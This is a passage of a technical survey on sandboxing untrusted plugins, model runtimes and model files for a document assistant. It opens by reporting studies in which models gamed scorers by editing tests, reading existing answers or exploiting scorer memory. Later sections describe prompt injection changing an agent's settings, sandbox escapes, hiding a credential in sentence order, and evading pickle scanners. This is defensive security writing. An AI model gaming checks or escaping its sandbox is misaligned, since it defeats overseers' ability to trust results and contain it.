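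The system was searching for high scores, and exploiting a weakness in the scorer was one way to get them. Nobody had attacked the system or asked it to cheat.

Models also obtained undeserved scores on KernelBench, a set of GPU programming tasks. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists common ways this happened. In one, a program did no work but passed because the scorer read its answer from memory that already held a result. Separating the scorer's memory from the program's would address that case. It would not help with two others on the list, in which the model called an existing library routine when the task was to write its own, or wrote a GPU program and never used it. A sandbox would not block those programs, because they stayed within their limits even though they did not do the task.

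METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) extends the evidence to several developers' models and to general software tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that models exploited bugs in its scoring code or subverted the task's set-up, even though they could recognise, when asked, that the user did not want this. The attempts, which METR says often succeeded, included changing the tests and accessing existing answers. Some of these exploits do not require a shared address space, since a separate process with write access to the test files could also carry them out.

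Reward hacking rates vary widely by task. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* cites a METR figure of almost 100% for the task of speeding up a training script. Its author chose that task as the most hackable, so the figure doesn't indicate the average rate.

Later work treats the problem as a normal part of building such systems. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model trained on 180 KernelBench tasks. Its developers found that cheating was prevalent, studied how it happened and added strict rule-based checks to prevent it. Such checks are well suited to known tricks. Sakana AI's follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, reports that existing benchmarks have exploitable loopholes and offers a new one with more varied tests. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* examines thousands of runs by three frontier models. It withholds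 some tasks from the agents so that scores gained by exploiting the visible tests can be compared with performance on the withheld tasks.

These experiments are on scoring, and summarising a folder gives a model less reason to interfere with its host. But they show that a check loses much of its value when the code under test can reach the checker's memory. The assistant's guarantee for component A includes a check by the host, which rejects any summary containing a sentence that is not in the folder. An in-process component could alter the host's copy of the documents or the checking function, and a summary with such a sentence would pass.

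### Code that runs before the user consents

A host that trusts its plugins usually asks the user for permission first, but this doesn't protect the user if the host has already loaded the code. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had this problem. It runs on a developer's own computer and asks whether to trust a folder before working in it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that ran before the user had agreed.

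In the most direct case, a developer downloaded someone else's project to review it. The project's settings file defined a hook, a command that runs automatically at a certain point. Claude Code read the settings during start-up, before asking whether the developer trusted the project. Because of this fault in the start-up code, a stranger's command ran on the developer's computer without consent. The other two cases had much the same structure.

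Anthropic fixed the problem by delaying the reading and execution of a project's configuration until the user had accepted the trust prompt. It advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and listening for local connections with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

OpenClaw had a similar flaw. GitLab's advisory *GHSA-99qw-6mr3-36qr* (March 2026) reports that OpenClaw automatically loaded plugins from the folder in which the user started it, with no separate step to install or trust them. A malicious project could run code as soon as someone started OpenClaw in its folder. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-27289*, version 2026.3.12 fixed this by requiring the user to mark the folder's plugins as trusted before any of them run.

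OpenClaw had three related faults in other code paths. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-41295*, untrusted plugins could run while the user was setting up or logging in to a messaging channel in versions before 2026.4.2. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-43571* (2026) describes a way to bypass the trust check when OpenClaw looked up channels to set up, in versions before 2026.4.10. Until version 2026.4.23, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-45004*, OpenClaw could also run a set-up module from the current folder. A host may load a plugin for many reasons, such as listing options or filling in a settings page, and each needs the same check. It is safer to load components through a single function that refuses any the user has not approved.

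The document assistant faces this risk because its users will point it at folders they have just downloaded. It should look for components only in its own installation directory and load them by full path. It should treat any file in a document folder that looks like a plugin or settings file as an ordinary document.

### Which components may share the assistant's process

Component A may run in the assistant's process if the assistant's developers treat it as part of the assistant, since it then joins the trusted computing base. They need to review the exact version they ship, check its hash before loading it and repeat the review for every update. They should also require a memory-safe language, since component A reads documents from strangers. If the assistant is meant to accept summarisers from any author, component A needs a boundary like those around the other components.

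Component B should stay out of the host's process if the model runs on the user's computer. Its guarantee covers every weights file and every runtime, and the runtime is typically a large body of compiled code that interprets a very large file from elsewhere. An error in the runtime would expose the mail credential, and running out of memory could crash the assistant. If a vendor runs the model, the local part of component B is only a small client that sends and receives text. The developers can review that client as they would component A and load it in-process, although it needs a network connection.

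Component C should not be loaded this way, because nobody can review its programs before they run. If the assistant is written in Python, the easiest and worst way to run them is with a built-in function that executes whatever text the model returns, inside the assistant's process and with access to everything in its memory. The agent loop is ordinary code, so the developers could review it and keep it in the assistant if the programs run somewhere else.

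OpenClaw similarly trusts the plugins that its user installs but not the model, which "is not a trusted principal" in its security model, according to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026). The advisory describes a flaw in a guard meant to stop the model from changing protected settings. The guard used a hand-maintained list of forbidden settings, which had fallen behind as OpenClaw added new ones. A prompt injection could therefore have led the model to make unsafe changes that survived a restart. OpenClaw rated the flaw high severity and replaced the list with a short list of settings the model may change, and the guard now refuses changes to any others.

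## Fencing a component inside a shared process

The document assistant's developers may want to keep a component in the assistant's process, where calls are fast, without giving it all of the assistant's rights. Several techniques put a boundary, called a fence, around the component's code within that process.

A fence must stop the component from reading or writing the host's memory and from making its own system calls, which the kernel would run with the assistant's rights. Some techniques prevent only one of these and need another mechanism to prevent the other.

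### Stack inspection in Java

Ordinary Java code cannot make up a memory address, so a fence for Java plugins mainly has to control which library functions they can use. Java's Security Manager did this from the first release. According to *JEP 411* (Mullan, 2021), it originally denied file and network access to applets, which were programs that browsers downloaded from websites. Java 1.2 extended it to all code, with a policy that granted each body of code specific permissions.

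When code requested a file, the Security Manager inspected the stack, the record of function calls in progress, and required every piece of code on it to have permission. Suppose component A may not read the mail credential, so it asks a trusted text library to open the file. The stack then contains the assistant, component A, the text library and Java's file class. Java refuses the request because component A lacks permission. A check of only the immediate caller would have allowed it, because the library has permission.

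Sometimes a library legitimately needs more access than its caller. *JEP 486*, by Mullan and Buckley, gives the example of a program that isn't allowed to read files but asks for the current time, which requires Java to read its own time-zone file. The time library marks that operation as privileged, so the inspection doesn't continue to the callers further up. This is safe only if those callers cannot influence which file the library opens.

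The fence therefore depends on a lot of library code. Mullan and Buckley count over 1,000 methods that had to check permissions and over 1,200 that had to raise their own privileges. A missing check, or a privileged operation that allowed too much, could let any plugin through the fence. Attackers found such faults while browsers still ran applets, and in January 2013 the US Department of Homeland Security advised people to disable Java in their browsers.

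OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, deprecated the Security Manager in Java 17 and permanently disabled it in JDK 24, released in March 2025, mainly because it was burdensome and little used. A later release will remove its programming interface, according to Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled*. A developer who wanted to restrict only file reading still had to work out and grant every other permission the program needed. An application also needed the permissions of the libraries it called, so many developers granted every permission. The checks were slow enough that Java left them off by default, and Mullan found only a handful of applications that shipped their own policies.

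Stack inspection could still support a guarantee for every plugin written purely in Java if all of those checks were correct, but keeping them correct took more work than OpenJDK could justify for so few users. Mullan and Buckley direct developers to containers, hypervisors and operating system mechanisms instead.

### Proxies and isolates in JavaScript

vm2 is a library that runs untrusted JavaScript inside a Node process. It places a proxy, a stand-in that intercepts every operation, between the sandboxed code and each host object that the code can reach. The fence holds only if no host object ever gets through without one.

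Isolating a component inside a shared JavaScript process is difficult because objects are linked to one another in many ways. An object inherits functions from its prototype, which is another object, and has a link to the function that constructed it. Errors can carry references to other objects, and so can promises, which represent results not yet available. A single unprotected host object can therefore give the component access, through ordinary language features, to functions that run with all of the host's rights.

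Patrik Simek, vm2's maintainer, discontinued the project in July 2023 after another critical escape and revived it in late 2025. The Hacker News' *Critical vm2 Node.js Flaw Allows Sandbox Escape and Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) reports a further escape in January 2026, caused by incomplete protection of promises. The Hacker News' *vm2 Node.js Library Vulnerabilities Enable Sandbox Escape and Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) lists a dozen more critical flaws from May, scored 9.1 to 10 out of 10 for severity.

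The total for the year is higher but harder to state exactly. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* has 45 entries under 2026. Some are close variants of each other, and others are information leaks or ways to exceed a time limit, so not all 45 are distinct full escapes. The list also omits several of the flaws from May.

Many of the flaws in GitLab's list let sandboxed code obtain or change host objects through errors, promises or prototypes. Several bypassed fixes for earlier ones. Changes to JavaScript engines can also make a sandbox vulnerable. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026) describes a full escape that affected only version 25 of Node, so a host could have become vulnerable by updating Node without changing vm2.

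Another group of flaws could be exploited only if the host allowed sandboxed code to use one of Node's built-in modules, such as those for encryption or databases. vm2 gave the code a read-only view of the module, which prevented it from changing the module but not from calling its functions. Those functions still ran with the host's rights, and some could load compiled code into the process.

vm2's maintainers are open about these limits. They expect researchers to find new bypasses and advise against using the library as the only defence. Its time limit covers only code that finishes before the call returns, and they acknowledge that sandboxed code can crash the Node process. The assistant could not rely on it for component A's limit of 30 seconds, let alone for protection of the credential.

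One recommended alternative to vm2 is isolated-vm, which runs sandboxed code in a separate isolate of V8, the JavaScript engine in Node and Chrome. Each isolate has its own heap, so the sandboxed code shares no ordinary objects with the host. Data crosses the boundary as copies or through special references that the host supplies. This removes the routes through shared objects that code repeatedly used to escape vm2.

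The code that copies the data can still fail. SecurityWeek's *Critical Isolated-vm Vulnerability Leads to RCE on Host* describes a flaw in which this C++ code examined data from the sandbox, then later read it again without checking whether it had changed. Sandboxed code could exploit this to crash the host process or potentially take control of it. The flaw affected any host that ran untrusted code in an isolate and shared even one reference with it. Versions 6.2.0 and 7.0.1 fixed the flaw.

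In this case V8's isolates worked, and the code connecting them failed. Researchers may not have examined isolated-vm and vm2 equally closely, so finding one flaw in the first and dozens in the second does not measure their relative security. But isolated-vm's developers have a limited amount of copying code to check, while vm2's have to anticipate every route between objects that JavaScript offers, including any that future versions of the language add.

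### Software fault isolation

A fence can also work on machine code, so it doesn't depend on the component's source language. Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues introduced this approach in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (1993). They gave each component a segment, a block of addresses that all begin with the same digits, and added instructions before each write to force the write's address into that block.

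Suppose the segment starts at 0x20000000 and the mask keeps the lowest 24 bits of an address. In hexadecimal notation, that is the last six digits. The component tries to write to 0x7F001234, where the host keeps its mail settings:

| Step | Address |
|---|---|
| Address the component asked for | 0x7F001234 |
| After keeping the lowest 24 bits | 0x00001234 |
| After adding the base, 0x20000000 | 0x20001234 |

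The write lands at 0x20001234, inside the component's own 16 MB segment. It may damage the component's data, but it does not change the mail settings. An address that was already in the segment comes out unchanged, so correct programs behave as before. The added instructions are kept fast by making no comparison, but as a result a faulty program keeps running without reporting an error. Wahbe and colleagues also describe a slower version that compares the leading digits of the address and stops the program if they are wrong.

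A component might jump past the masking instructions and execute the write directly. To guard against this, Wahbe and colleagues reserved certain registers, which are storage locations in the processor, for the added code. Every write takes its address from a reserved register that always holds an address in the segment, so the write stays in the segment even if the component skips the mask. Similar masking keeps jumps within the component's code. The component cannot make system calls directly and must use entry points that the host provides.

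Masking writes and jumps slowed the test programs by about 4% on average. Masking reads as well increased the slowdown to roughly 20% on one of the test machines. Masking only writes and jumps protects the host's integrity but lets the component read the mail credential, so the assistant would need to have reads masked too. Later designs have narrowed the difference in speed. *Lightweight Fault Isolation* (Yedidia, 2024) reports an overhead of about 7% on 64-bit ARM processors with reads included.

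The host can run a verifier that examines the finished machine code and rejects it if any write, read or jump lacks its protective instructions. The host then does not need to trust the compiler that added them. The trusted computing base is the verifier, the host's entry points and the processor.

### Proofs and validators

Proof-carrying code goes further and removes most run-time checks. Necula and Lee presented it in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996). The host publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain addresses. The supplier sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. From the program's instructions, the host derives a logical formula that is true only if the program obeys the policy, then checks that the proof establishes that formula. If someone alters the program, the formula normally changes and the old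 proof fails. An altered program that still passes the check also obeys the policy.

This does not contradict Rice's theorem, because the host only has to check a proof that the supplier has found. The host rejects even safe programs if their suppliers cannot produce a proof. Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic inside the kernel. Checking each proof took at most a few milliseconds, and the filters then ran without further checks.

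The host has to trust the proof checker and the program that derives the formula. In *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (2001), Appel put that program at 23,000 lines of C in one implementation. He proposed starting from a formal description of the processor instead, so that hosts would have to trust far less code. The proofs are also practical only for some properties. A compiler can generate a proof of memory safety, but no compiler could prove that component C's summary is honest.

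Google's Native Client let Chrome run compiled code from websites if the code followed rules that made it easy to inspect. Inspection is hard on x86 processors because their instructions vary in length. Starting one byte later can turn the same bytes into different instructions, so a program could hide a system call inside a harmless-looking instruction. The rules, described by Yee and colleagues in *Native Client* (2009), prohibited instructions from crossing a 32-byte boundary and required every computed jump to land on one. A validator could then find every instruction that could run by reading the code from start to finish.

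Native Client's validator rejected direct system calls and anything else that could bypass the sandbox. Its core had fewer than 600 C statements, and the average slowdown on a standard set of programs was below 5%. A public contest that Google ran in 2009 still found flaws in the system. *RockSalt* (Morrisett et al., 2012) describes a smaller and faster validator and proves it correct against a formal model of the processor. Google later abandoned Native Client in favour of WebAssembly, which other browser makers also supported.

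### WebAssembly's memory and imports

WebAssembly is an instruction format for a simple imaginary processor. Developers compile programs in C, Rust and other languages into modules in this format, and an engine translates the modules into instructions for the real processor. All major browsers include an engine, and other programs can embed one such as Wasmtime.

A module normally keeps its data in a linear memory, an array of bytes numbered from zero. It refers to the data by position in this array and cannot express an address in the host. Suppose the assistant gives component A a linear memory of 64 MB. If the component tries to write to position 0x7F001234, which is beyond the end of the array, the engine stops the component. Software fault isolation with a mask would have redirected the write instead.

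The engine can often detect accesses outside the linear memory without explicitly comparing each address with a limit. On a 64-bit computer, it can reserve several gigabytes of addresses for the linear memory, enough to cover any position a 32-bit module can refer to, and leave the unused part inaccessible. The processor then detects any access beyond the end. The engine also checks the whole module before running it and keeps the module's code and return addresses outside the linear memory.

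A module can still corrupt its own data. Lehmann, Kinder and Pradel (2020), in *Everything Old Is New Again*, found that some memory errors are easier to exploit inside a WebAssembly module than in an ordinary program, because the module lacks common protections. An attacker could use a malicious document to exploit such an error and control component A's summary, but would not gain access to the assistant's memory or files beyond what component A already had.

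WebAssembly has no system call instruction. A module lists the functions it imports, and the host supplies each one when it starts the module. Component A could work with just two functions, one that returns the next part of the selected folder and one that accepts the summary. With only these, it could not open a network connection. If the host supplied a function for opening any path on the disk, it would remove most of this protection.

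The engine also lets the host stop a component, which plain in-process loading does not. Wasmtime can add code that counts a module's work or checks for a deadline at regular points, so the assistant can end an infinite loop after 30 seconds. These checks do not interrupt the host's own functions, so a slow imported function needs a separate time limit. Wasmtime can also cap the module's linear memory.

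WebAssembly's slowdown relative to native code varies a good deal between programs and engines. In *Bringing the Web up to Speed with WebAssembly* (2017), Haas and colleagues found that nearly all of a set of small numerical programs took less than twice as long as native code, and several were within 10%. In *Not So Fast* (2019), Jangda and colleagues tested larger programs and measured average slowdowns of 45% in Firefox and 55% in Chrome.

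### Compiler faults and verified compilers

An engine's compiler must preserve memory limits when it produces native code, so a compiler error can break the fence for every module. In 2023, Wasmtime's developers disclosed a flaw, rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity, in which the compiler miscalculated some addresses and a module could read and write memory outside its array.

Researchers have tried two ways of relying less on the compiler. Johnson and colleagues' VeriWasm (2021) inspects the native code after compilation, much as Native Client's validator did. If the compiler omits a necessary limit, the inspection should fail before the code runs. *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly* (Bosamiya, Lim and Parno, 2022) presents a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output stays inside the sandbox.

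More recently, in *Scaling Instruction-Selection Verification against Authoritative ISA Semantics*, McLoughlin and colleagues (2025) applied verification to Cranelift, the widely used compiler in Wasmtime. They verified nearly all the rules it uses to choose 64-bit ARM instructions for the core WebAssembly language, and found new bugs. Choosing instructions is one stage of compilation, so errors in other stages or in the rest of the engine could still break the fence.

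### WebAssembly for agent tools

Developers have started using WebAssembly for the tools that agents call. Microsoft's Wassette, released in August 2025, runs these tools as WebAssembly components on Wasmtime and gives them no access to files or the network until someone grants it. This approach suits tools that a developer compiles in advance, and the assistant could treat them much like component A.

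Component C poses a different problem, because models usually write their programs in Python. The host can compile a Python interpreter to WebAssembly once and use it to run whatever the model writes. Pyodide is a widely used interpreter of this kind. The fence then confines the interpreter, whatever program it runs.

Pyodide's connection to the host needs as much attention as isolated-vm's. Pyodide normally runs inside a JavaScript environment and lets Python code use JavaScript objects. n8n, a workflow automation tool, used Pyodide to run its users' Python code and tried to block dangerous functions with a blocklist. Researchers found that a user who could edit a workflow could get past these restrictions and run commands on the host with n8n's privileges. The flaw, CVE-2025-68668, lay in what the surrounding JavaScript environment made available, and exploiting it did not require breaking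 WebAssembly's memory limits. n8n moved to running Python in a separate process by default.

### Checking returned values with RLBox

The host can also damage itself by trusting what a component returns. Suppose component A reports that its summary is 20,000 characters long but supplies only 500. If the assistant copies 20,000 characters without checking the length, it may read past the end of the component's memory. The assistant also has to convert and check any position in a linear memory before using it, because that position is not a valid address in the host.

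RLBox, a C++ library described in *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (Narayan et al., 2020), makes such checks difficult to forget. It marks every value from a sandboxed component as tainted, and if the host uses a tainted value where it needs a trusted one, the program does not compile until the developer adds a check. RLBox can also copy a value into the host's memory before checking it, which prevents the component from changing it between the check and its use. The flaw in isolated-vm's copying code allowed this kind of change.

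Narayan and colleagues found that RLBox had only a minor effect on how quickly pages loaded. Firefox first used it for a font library and in 2021 extended it to several others, which it compiles to WebAssembly and then to native code. Some of these libraries parse complicated files from strangers, as component A does. RLBox ensures that a check exists, but the developer has to get it right. A check that accepts any length below one million would compile but still be wrong for a buffer of 20,000 characters.

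### Memory protection keys and CHERI

Processors can enforce some of these limits themselves. Intel's memory protection keys let a program divide its memory into up to 16 groups. A register records which groups the running code may read or write, and the program can change it with one quick instruction and no system call. The assistant could put its credential in one group and turn off access to that group before calling a component.

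A component fenced with memory protection keys could turn its access back on, because any code in the process can execute the instruction that changes access. *ERIM* (Vahldiek-Oberwagner et al., 2019) addresses this by inspecting the component's code and removing or guarding every occurrence of the instruction. It measured an overhead of less than 1% at 100,000 switches per second. A host that runs changing code has to inspect each new piece. *PKU Pitfalls* (Connor et al., 2020) then showed that a component could get around such systems through system calls, some of which make the kernel access memory on a program's behalf without respecting the keys. A host that uses protection keys therefore has to restrict system calls as well.

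CHERI, a design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a region of memory and grant permission to use it. Each capability records the start and end of its region and the operations it allows. The processor checks these on every access and uses a hidden tag to detect forgeries. If a component overwrites a stored capability with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag, and the result can't be used to access memory.

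A host could give component A capabilities for the text of the selected folder and for a buffer to hold the summary. The component could narrow these capabilities, for example to one document, but not widen them. As with protection keys, the operating system has to ensure that system calls respect the same limits. Arm built a test CHERI processor called Morello, and researchers estimated from it that an optimised design would slow a standard set of programs by a few per cent. Existing programs usually need recompiling and sometimes need source code changes. Few desktop users have suitable processors, so a product like the document assistant cannot yet depend on CHERI.

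The figures below come from different programs and machines, so they give only a rough idea of relative cost.

| Fence | Reported slowdown | What must work correctly, besides the processor |
|---|---|---|
| Software fault isolation | About 4% without reads; 7% to 20% with them | Verifier and host entry points |
| Proof-carrying code | Little after the initial check | Formula generator, proof checker and safety policy |
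| Native Client | Below 5% on average | Validator and the services it offered |
| WebAssembly | 45% to 55% on larger programs in 2019 browsers | Compiler or output verifier, engine and imported functions |
| Memory protection keys | Below 1% at 100,000 switches per second | Code inspection, switching code and kernel restrictions |
| CHERI | A few per cent, estimated for an optimised design | Operating system and code that hands out capabilities |

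### Spectre and confidentiality in one process

Even a correct fence can leak the host's data, because a processor waiting for the result of a check often guesses it and continues. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the work, but data it fetched in the meantime may remain in its cache, a small and fast memory. Later accesses to that data take less time, and code that can measure the difference may be able to infer values it was never allowed to read. Kocher and colleagues described this type of attack, Spectre, in 2018.

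A processor may guess that a bounds check on linear memory will pass, and read beyond the end before the check fails. Masking the address keeps that guess from causing an out-of-bounds read, but processors also guess where jumps will lead and may briefly skip the mask. McIlroy and colleagues at Google (2019) concluded in *Spectre is here to stay* that untrusted code could use such effects to read all memory in its address space. They found no software defence that covered every variant, and browser makers came to rely on separate processes for different websites.

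A Spectre attack can leave integrity intact because the processor doesn't make writes permanent until it has confirmed the predictions behind them. A component that exploits Spectre may read the assistant's settings but cannot change them this way. However, if it reads a secret that lets it act elsewhere, such as the mail credential, the leak can threaten integrity too.

Cloudflare, which runs many customers' JavaScript programs in shared processes, uses two partial defences. It stops its clock from advancing while a program computes, and it moves suspicious programs into their own processes. Compilers can also add partial protection, but this can slow programs down. *Swivel* (Narayan et al., 2021) reports slowdowns from about 3% to 240% across the programs tested for the versions with the strongest guarantees.

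Component A has no network connection, so it would still need another way to get the credential out of the assistant. It could hide the credential in its summary, which the user may email to someone. The assistant rejects sentences that are not in the folder, but component A can still choose their order. There are 68! ways to arrange 68 different sentences, which is enough to encode 320 bits, the size of a 40-character token. The simplest protection is to keep the credential out of any process that runs untrusted code.

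### Which fences cover every program

Software fault isolation, Native Client, WebAssembly and CHERI can support a claim about every program because they apply the same limits to each instruction. Proof-carrying code supports the claim for every program the host accepts. Memory protection keys support it only if the host also inspects the code and restricts its system calls. vm2 is a poor basis for such a claim because people have so often found new ways around its proxies.

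For the document assistant, WebAssembly is the most practical of these today. It would allow component A to come from any author, whereas plain in-process loading required the developers to review each version. They would need to do the following:

- Import only the functions that summarising a folder requires, and write each on the assumption that its caller is malicious.
- Check every returned value, after copying it out of the component's memory.
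- Set limits on time and memory, including time spent in imported functions.
- Install security updates for the engine quickly, and verify its compiled output where a suitable verifier exists.
- Keep the mail credential and other documents' contents in a different process.

These measures prevent component A from changing the user's files as long as a fairly small and widely used body of code works correctly. They prevent it from reading a secret only if the secret is also kept outside the shared process.

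Component B fits less well. Its guarantee allows 16 GB of memory, but a standard 32-bit linear memory holds at most 4 GB. The 2025 version of WebAssembly permits larger memories, though engines then normally need explicit bounds checks, which slow the program down. Large models also usually run on graphics processors. A module can call an imported function to have the host do that work, but then the model's runtime, the part that the assistant's developers wanted to confine, runs outside the fence with the host's rights.

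Component C can run simple calculations in an interpreter inside WebAssembly. Unpacking archives and reading spreadsheets often requires compiled libraries, each of which must also work inside WebAssembly. If the developers import more host functions to make up for missing features, they add more places where the fence can fail. A separate process would let component C use ordinary software and keep the assistant's memory out of component C's address space.

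## Loading a trained model file without running its code

The document assistant's developers did not make the files that Component B, the language model, depends on. They would typically download the weights from a model hub, a website where people share trained models. The largest hub, Hugging Face, hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). Some file formats mix the weights with instructions that run when the runtime loads the file.

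### What a model download contains

A language model usually comes as a repository, a folder of related files. The largest files hold the weights as tensors, which are arrays of numbers with a name, a shape and a number format. A configuration file describes the architecture, such as the number of layers, and a tokenizer file lists the text fragments the model works with. The runtime builds the layers and copies each tensor into place.

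Code can enter through the weights file or through Python files elsewhere in the repository. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, is the main example of a weights format that runs code. A pickle file is a program for a small virtual machine. To restore a tensor, the program might import PyTorch's function for rebuilding tensors, call it with the right shape and number format, and store the result under the name "layer 1". (PyTorch is a widely used machine-learning library.)

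*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts pickle's security-sensitive instructions into those that import a function or class, those that call it, and those that change an existing object. Harmless models need all three. But pickle does not limit which functions a file may import, so a file can also call one that runs operating system commands.

### Formats that hold only data

Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, has no instructions for the loader to run. Hugging Face gives its layout as follows:

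| Part | Length | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Header length | 8 bytes | The number N, as an unsigned little-endian integer |
| Header | N bytes | JSON text giving each tensor's name, number format, shape, and start and end offsets |
| Data | The rest of the file | The tensors' numbers |

Suppose the first tensor has two rows and three columns of 16-bit numbers. It takes up 12 bytes, so its offsets are 0 and 12, counted from the start of the data. If the data follows an 8-byte length field and an 80-byte header, the tensor occupies bytes 88 to 99 of the file. The loader can check that the offsets match the shape and fall inside the file, then copy the bytes. It never looks up a function named in the file, so normal loading doesn't execute code from the file.

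GGUF, a popular format for running language models on personal computers, also holds only data. By contrast, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *PickleBall* that ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel permit operations that an attacker could abuse in some settings, although they knew of no real attacks that used them.

### Restricted loaders

Some models are available only as pickle files. PyTorch has a restricted loader for them, the weights-only unpickler, which imports only functions and classes on a short list. PyTorch has used it by default since version 2.6.

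The short list excludes many harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained at least one file that the restricted loader would reject. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Some libraries turn the restriction off to keep such models working, so a developer who calls the library's loading function may not be protected.

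PickleBall, the loader that Kellas and colleagues propose, has a separate list of permitted classes and functions for each library. It builds the list by analysing the library's source code to find which classes its models contain and which functions restore them. In tests, it loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and stopped all 84 malicious ones. Most of the harmless models it rejected were YOLO image-recognition models, some of which need a general-purpose Python function that attackers also use. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still try to do harm by combining permitted functions.

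Restricted loaders can also have flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes one in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier that let a malicious file run code even with the restriction on. It has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, PyTorch's documentation had called this loading method safe, so developers who followed its advice were exposed.

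The list of permitted names is also only as trustworthy as the installed code those names refer to. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports a test attack that got past the restricted loader because nothing checked the integrity of that code.

### Code that comes with the repository

A safe weights format does not protect the host if the runtime also executes Python files from the same repository. Researchers include these files when a model has an architecture that standard libraries lack. Hugging Face's transformers library runs them only if the developer sets the trust_remote_code option, but the code then has all the permissions of the loading process.

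Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. They identified it mainly by tags and file names, so some of these models may load without it. The share was 3.2% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope, two smaller hubs. Text generation models made up 64.4% of the Hugging Face models with custom code, so developers choosing a model for component B are fairly likely to come across one that includes it.

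Siddiq and colleagues also ran several model-file scanners on these repositories. The scanners reported nothing in the code that can run during loading, but this is weak evidence that the code is safe, because they mainly examine weights files.

The assistant can refuse all repository code by leaving the option off and accepting only architectures built into its runtime. It should also refuse custom operators, which are extra operations that a model's author supplies as a compiled library, because a runtime that accepts them is doing ordinary dynamic loading. These restrictions rule out code supplied alongside the weights, but the assistant cannot use a model with a new architecture until the runtime's developers add support for it.

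Refusing to run code from a model file is necessary even when the supplier has a good reputation. Siddiq and colleagues describe how an attacker could take over a trusted account or alter a copy of the model saved on the user's computer.

### Unsafe and malicious files on model hubs

Pickle is still common, though probably less so among new models. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Qin and colleagues found them in 929 of 10,023 popular repositories (9.3%) created between July 2025 and June 2026. The difference does not measure a decline, because Kellas and colleagues included older repositories and identified formats by file extension alone.

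Download figures also overstate how often people load pickle files. Repositories containing pickle had about 2.1 billion downloads a month in March 2025, but about 1.7 billion of these were from repositories that also offered safetensors.

Known malicious models are rare. Pradhan and colleagues cite one search that found 91 among about 760,000 models (roughly one in 8,400) and another that found 14 among 12,793 (roughly one in 900). The searches used different samples and detectors, and neither count includes malicious files that the detector missed.

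Hubs rely on scanners, which examine a file before anyone loads it. Most scanners compare the functions a file imports with lists of safe or dangerous ones. Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The percentages below cover only the files that each scanner managed to scan.

| Scanner | Files scanned, out of 1,051 | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
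|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% |

ModelScan's 8.4% miss rate represents seven of the 83 malicious files it scanned. It failed to scan another nine, so 16 of the 92 malicious files would have produced no warning. PickleScan's 0% also excludes at least seven malicious files that it could not scan.

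False alarms are a serious problem when malicious files are so rare. Suppose one file in 900 is malicious and a scanner flags every malicious file and 28.7% of harmless ones. Among 90,000 files, it would flag 100 malicious files and about 25,800 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 260 would be real. At DITTO's false alarm rate, about one in seven would be real. Ordinary files may cause fewer false alarms than the files in this benchmark, many of which Hugging Face had failed to scan or wrongly labelled unsafe.

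DITTO follows the pickle program without executing its dangerous steps, then uses a language model to assess whether those steps look malicious. Its results are promising, but its developers also built the benchmark, and the results depend heavily on which language model is used. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. A file could also contain a prompt injection aimed at the language model. One such injection failed in a preliminary test, but Qin and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated ones might succeed.

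Scanners do worse against people who try to evade them. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) identified 22 ways in which five common machine-learning libraries load pickle data. Existing scanners missed 19 of them entirely. Pradhan and colleagues measured a 63% evasion rate for their most effective attack across ten scanners. A scan is therefore useful as an extra warning, but it cannot guarantee that every weights file is safe.

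### Parser faults in inference runtimes

A data-only format still needs a parser, the code that reads the file and locates its contents. If a GGUF or safetensors header contains a false length and the parser doesn't check it, the parser may write beyond the memory it reserved. In a language such as C++, an attacker can sometimes use that error to run code.

In early 2024, researchers at Cisco Talos and Databricks separately disclosed memory errors in the GGUF parser of llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models. A malformed file could trigger these errors and possibly execute code. The project's developers fixed them.

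Data-only loading has a smaller trusted computing base than pickle, but the parser is still part of it. Safetensors is easier to defend than most formats because its layout is simple. Kellas and colleagues report that it has also had independent security audits. Its main library is written in Rust, which prevents most memory errors. But checking the weights file alone is not enough, because the runtime also interprets the configuration and tokenizer and computes with tensors whose shapes the file's author chose.

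### Backdoors in the weights

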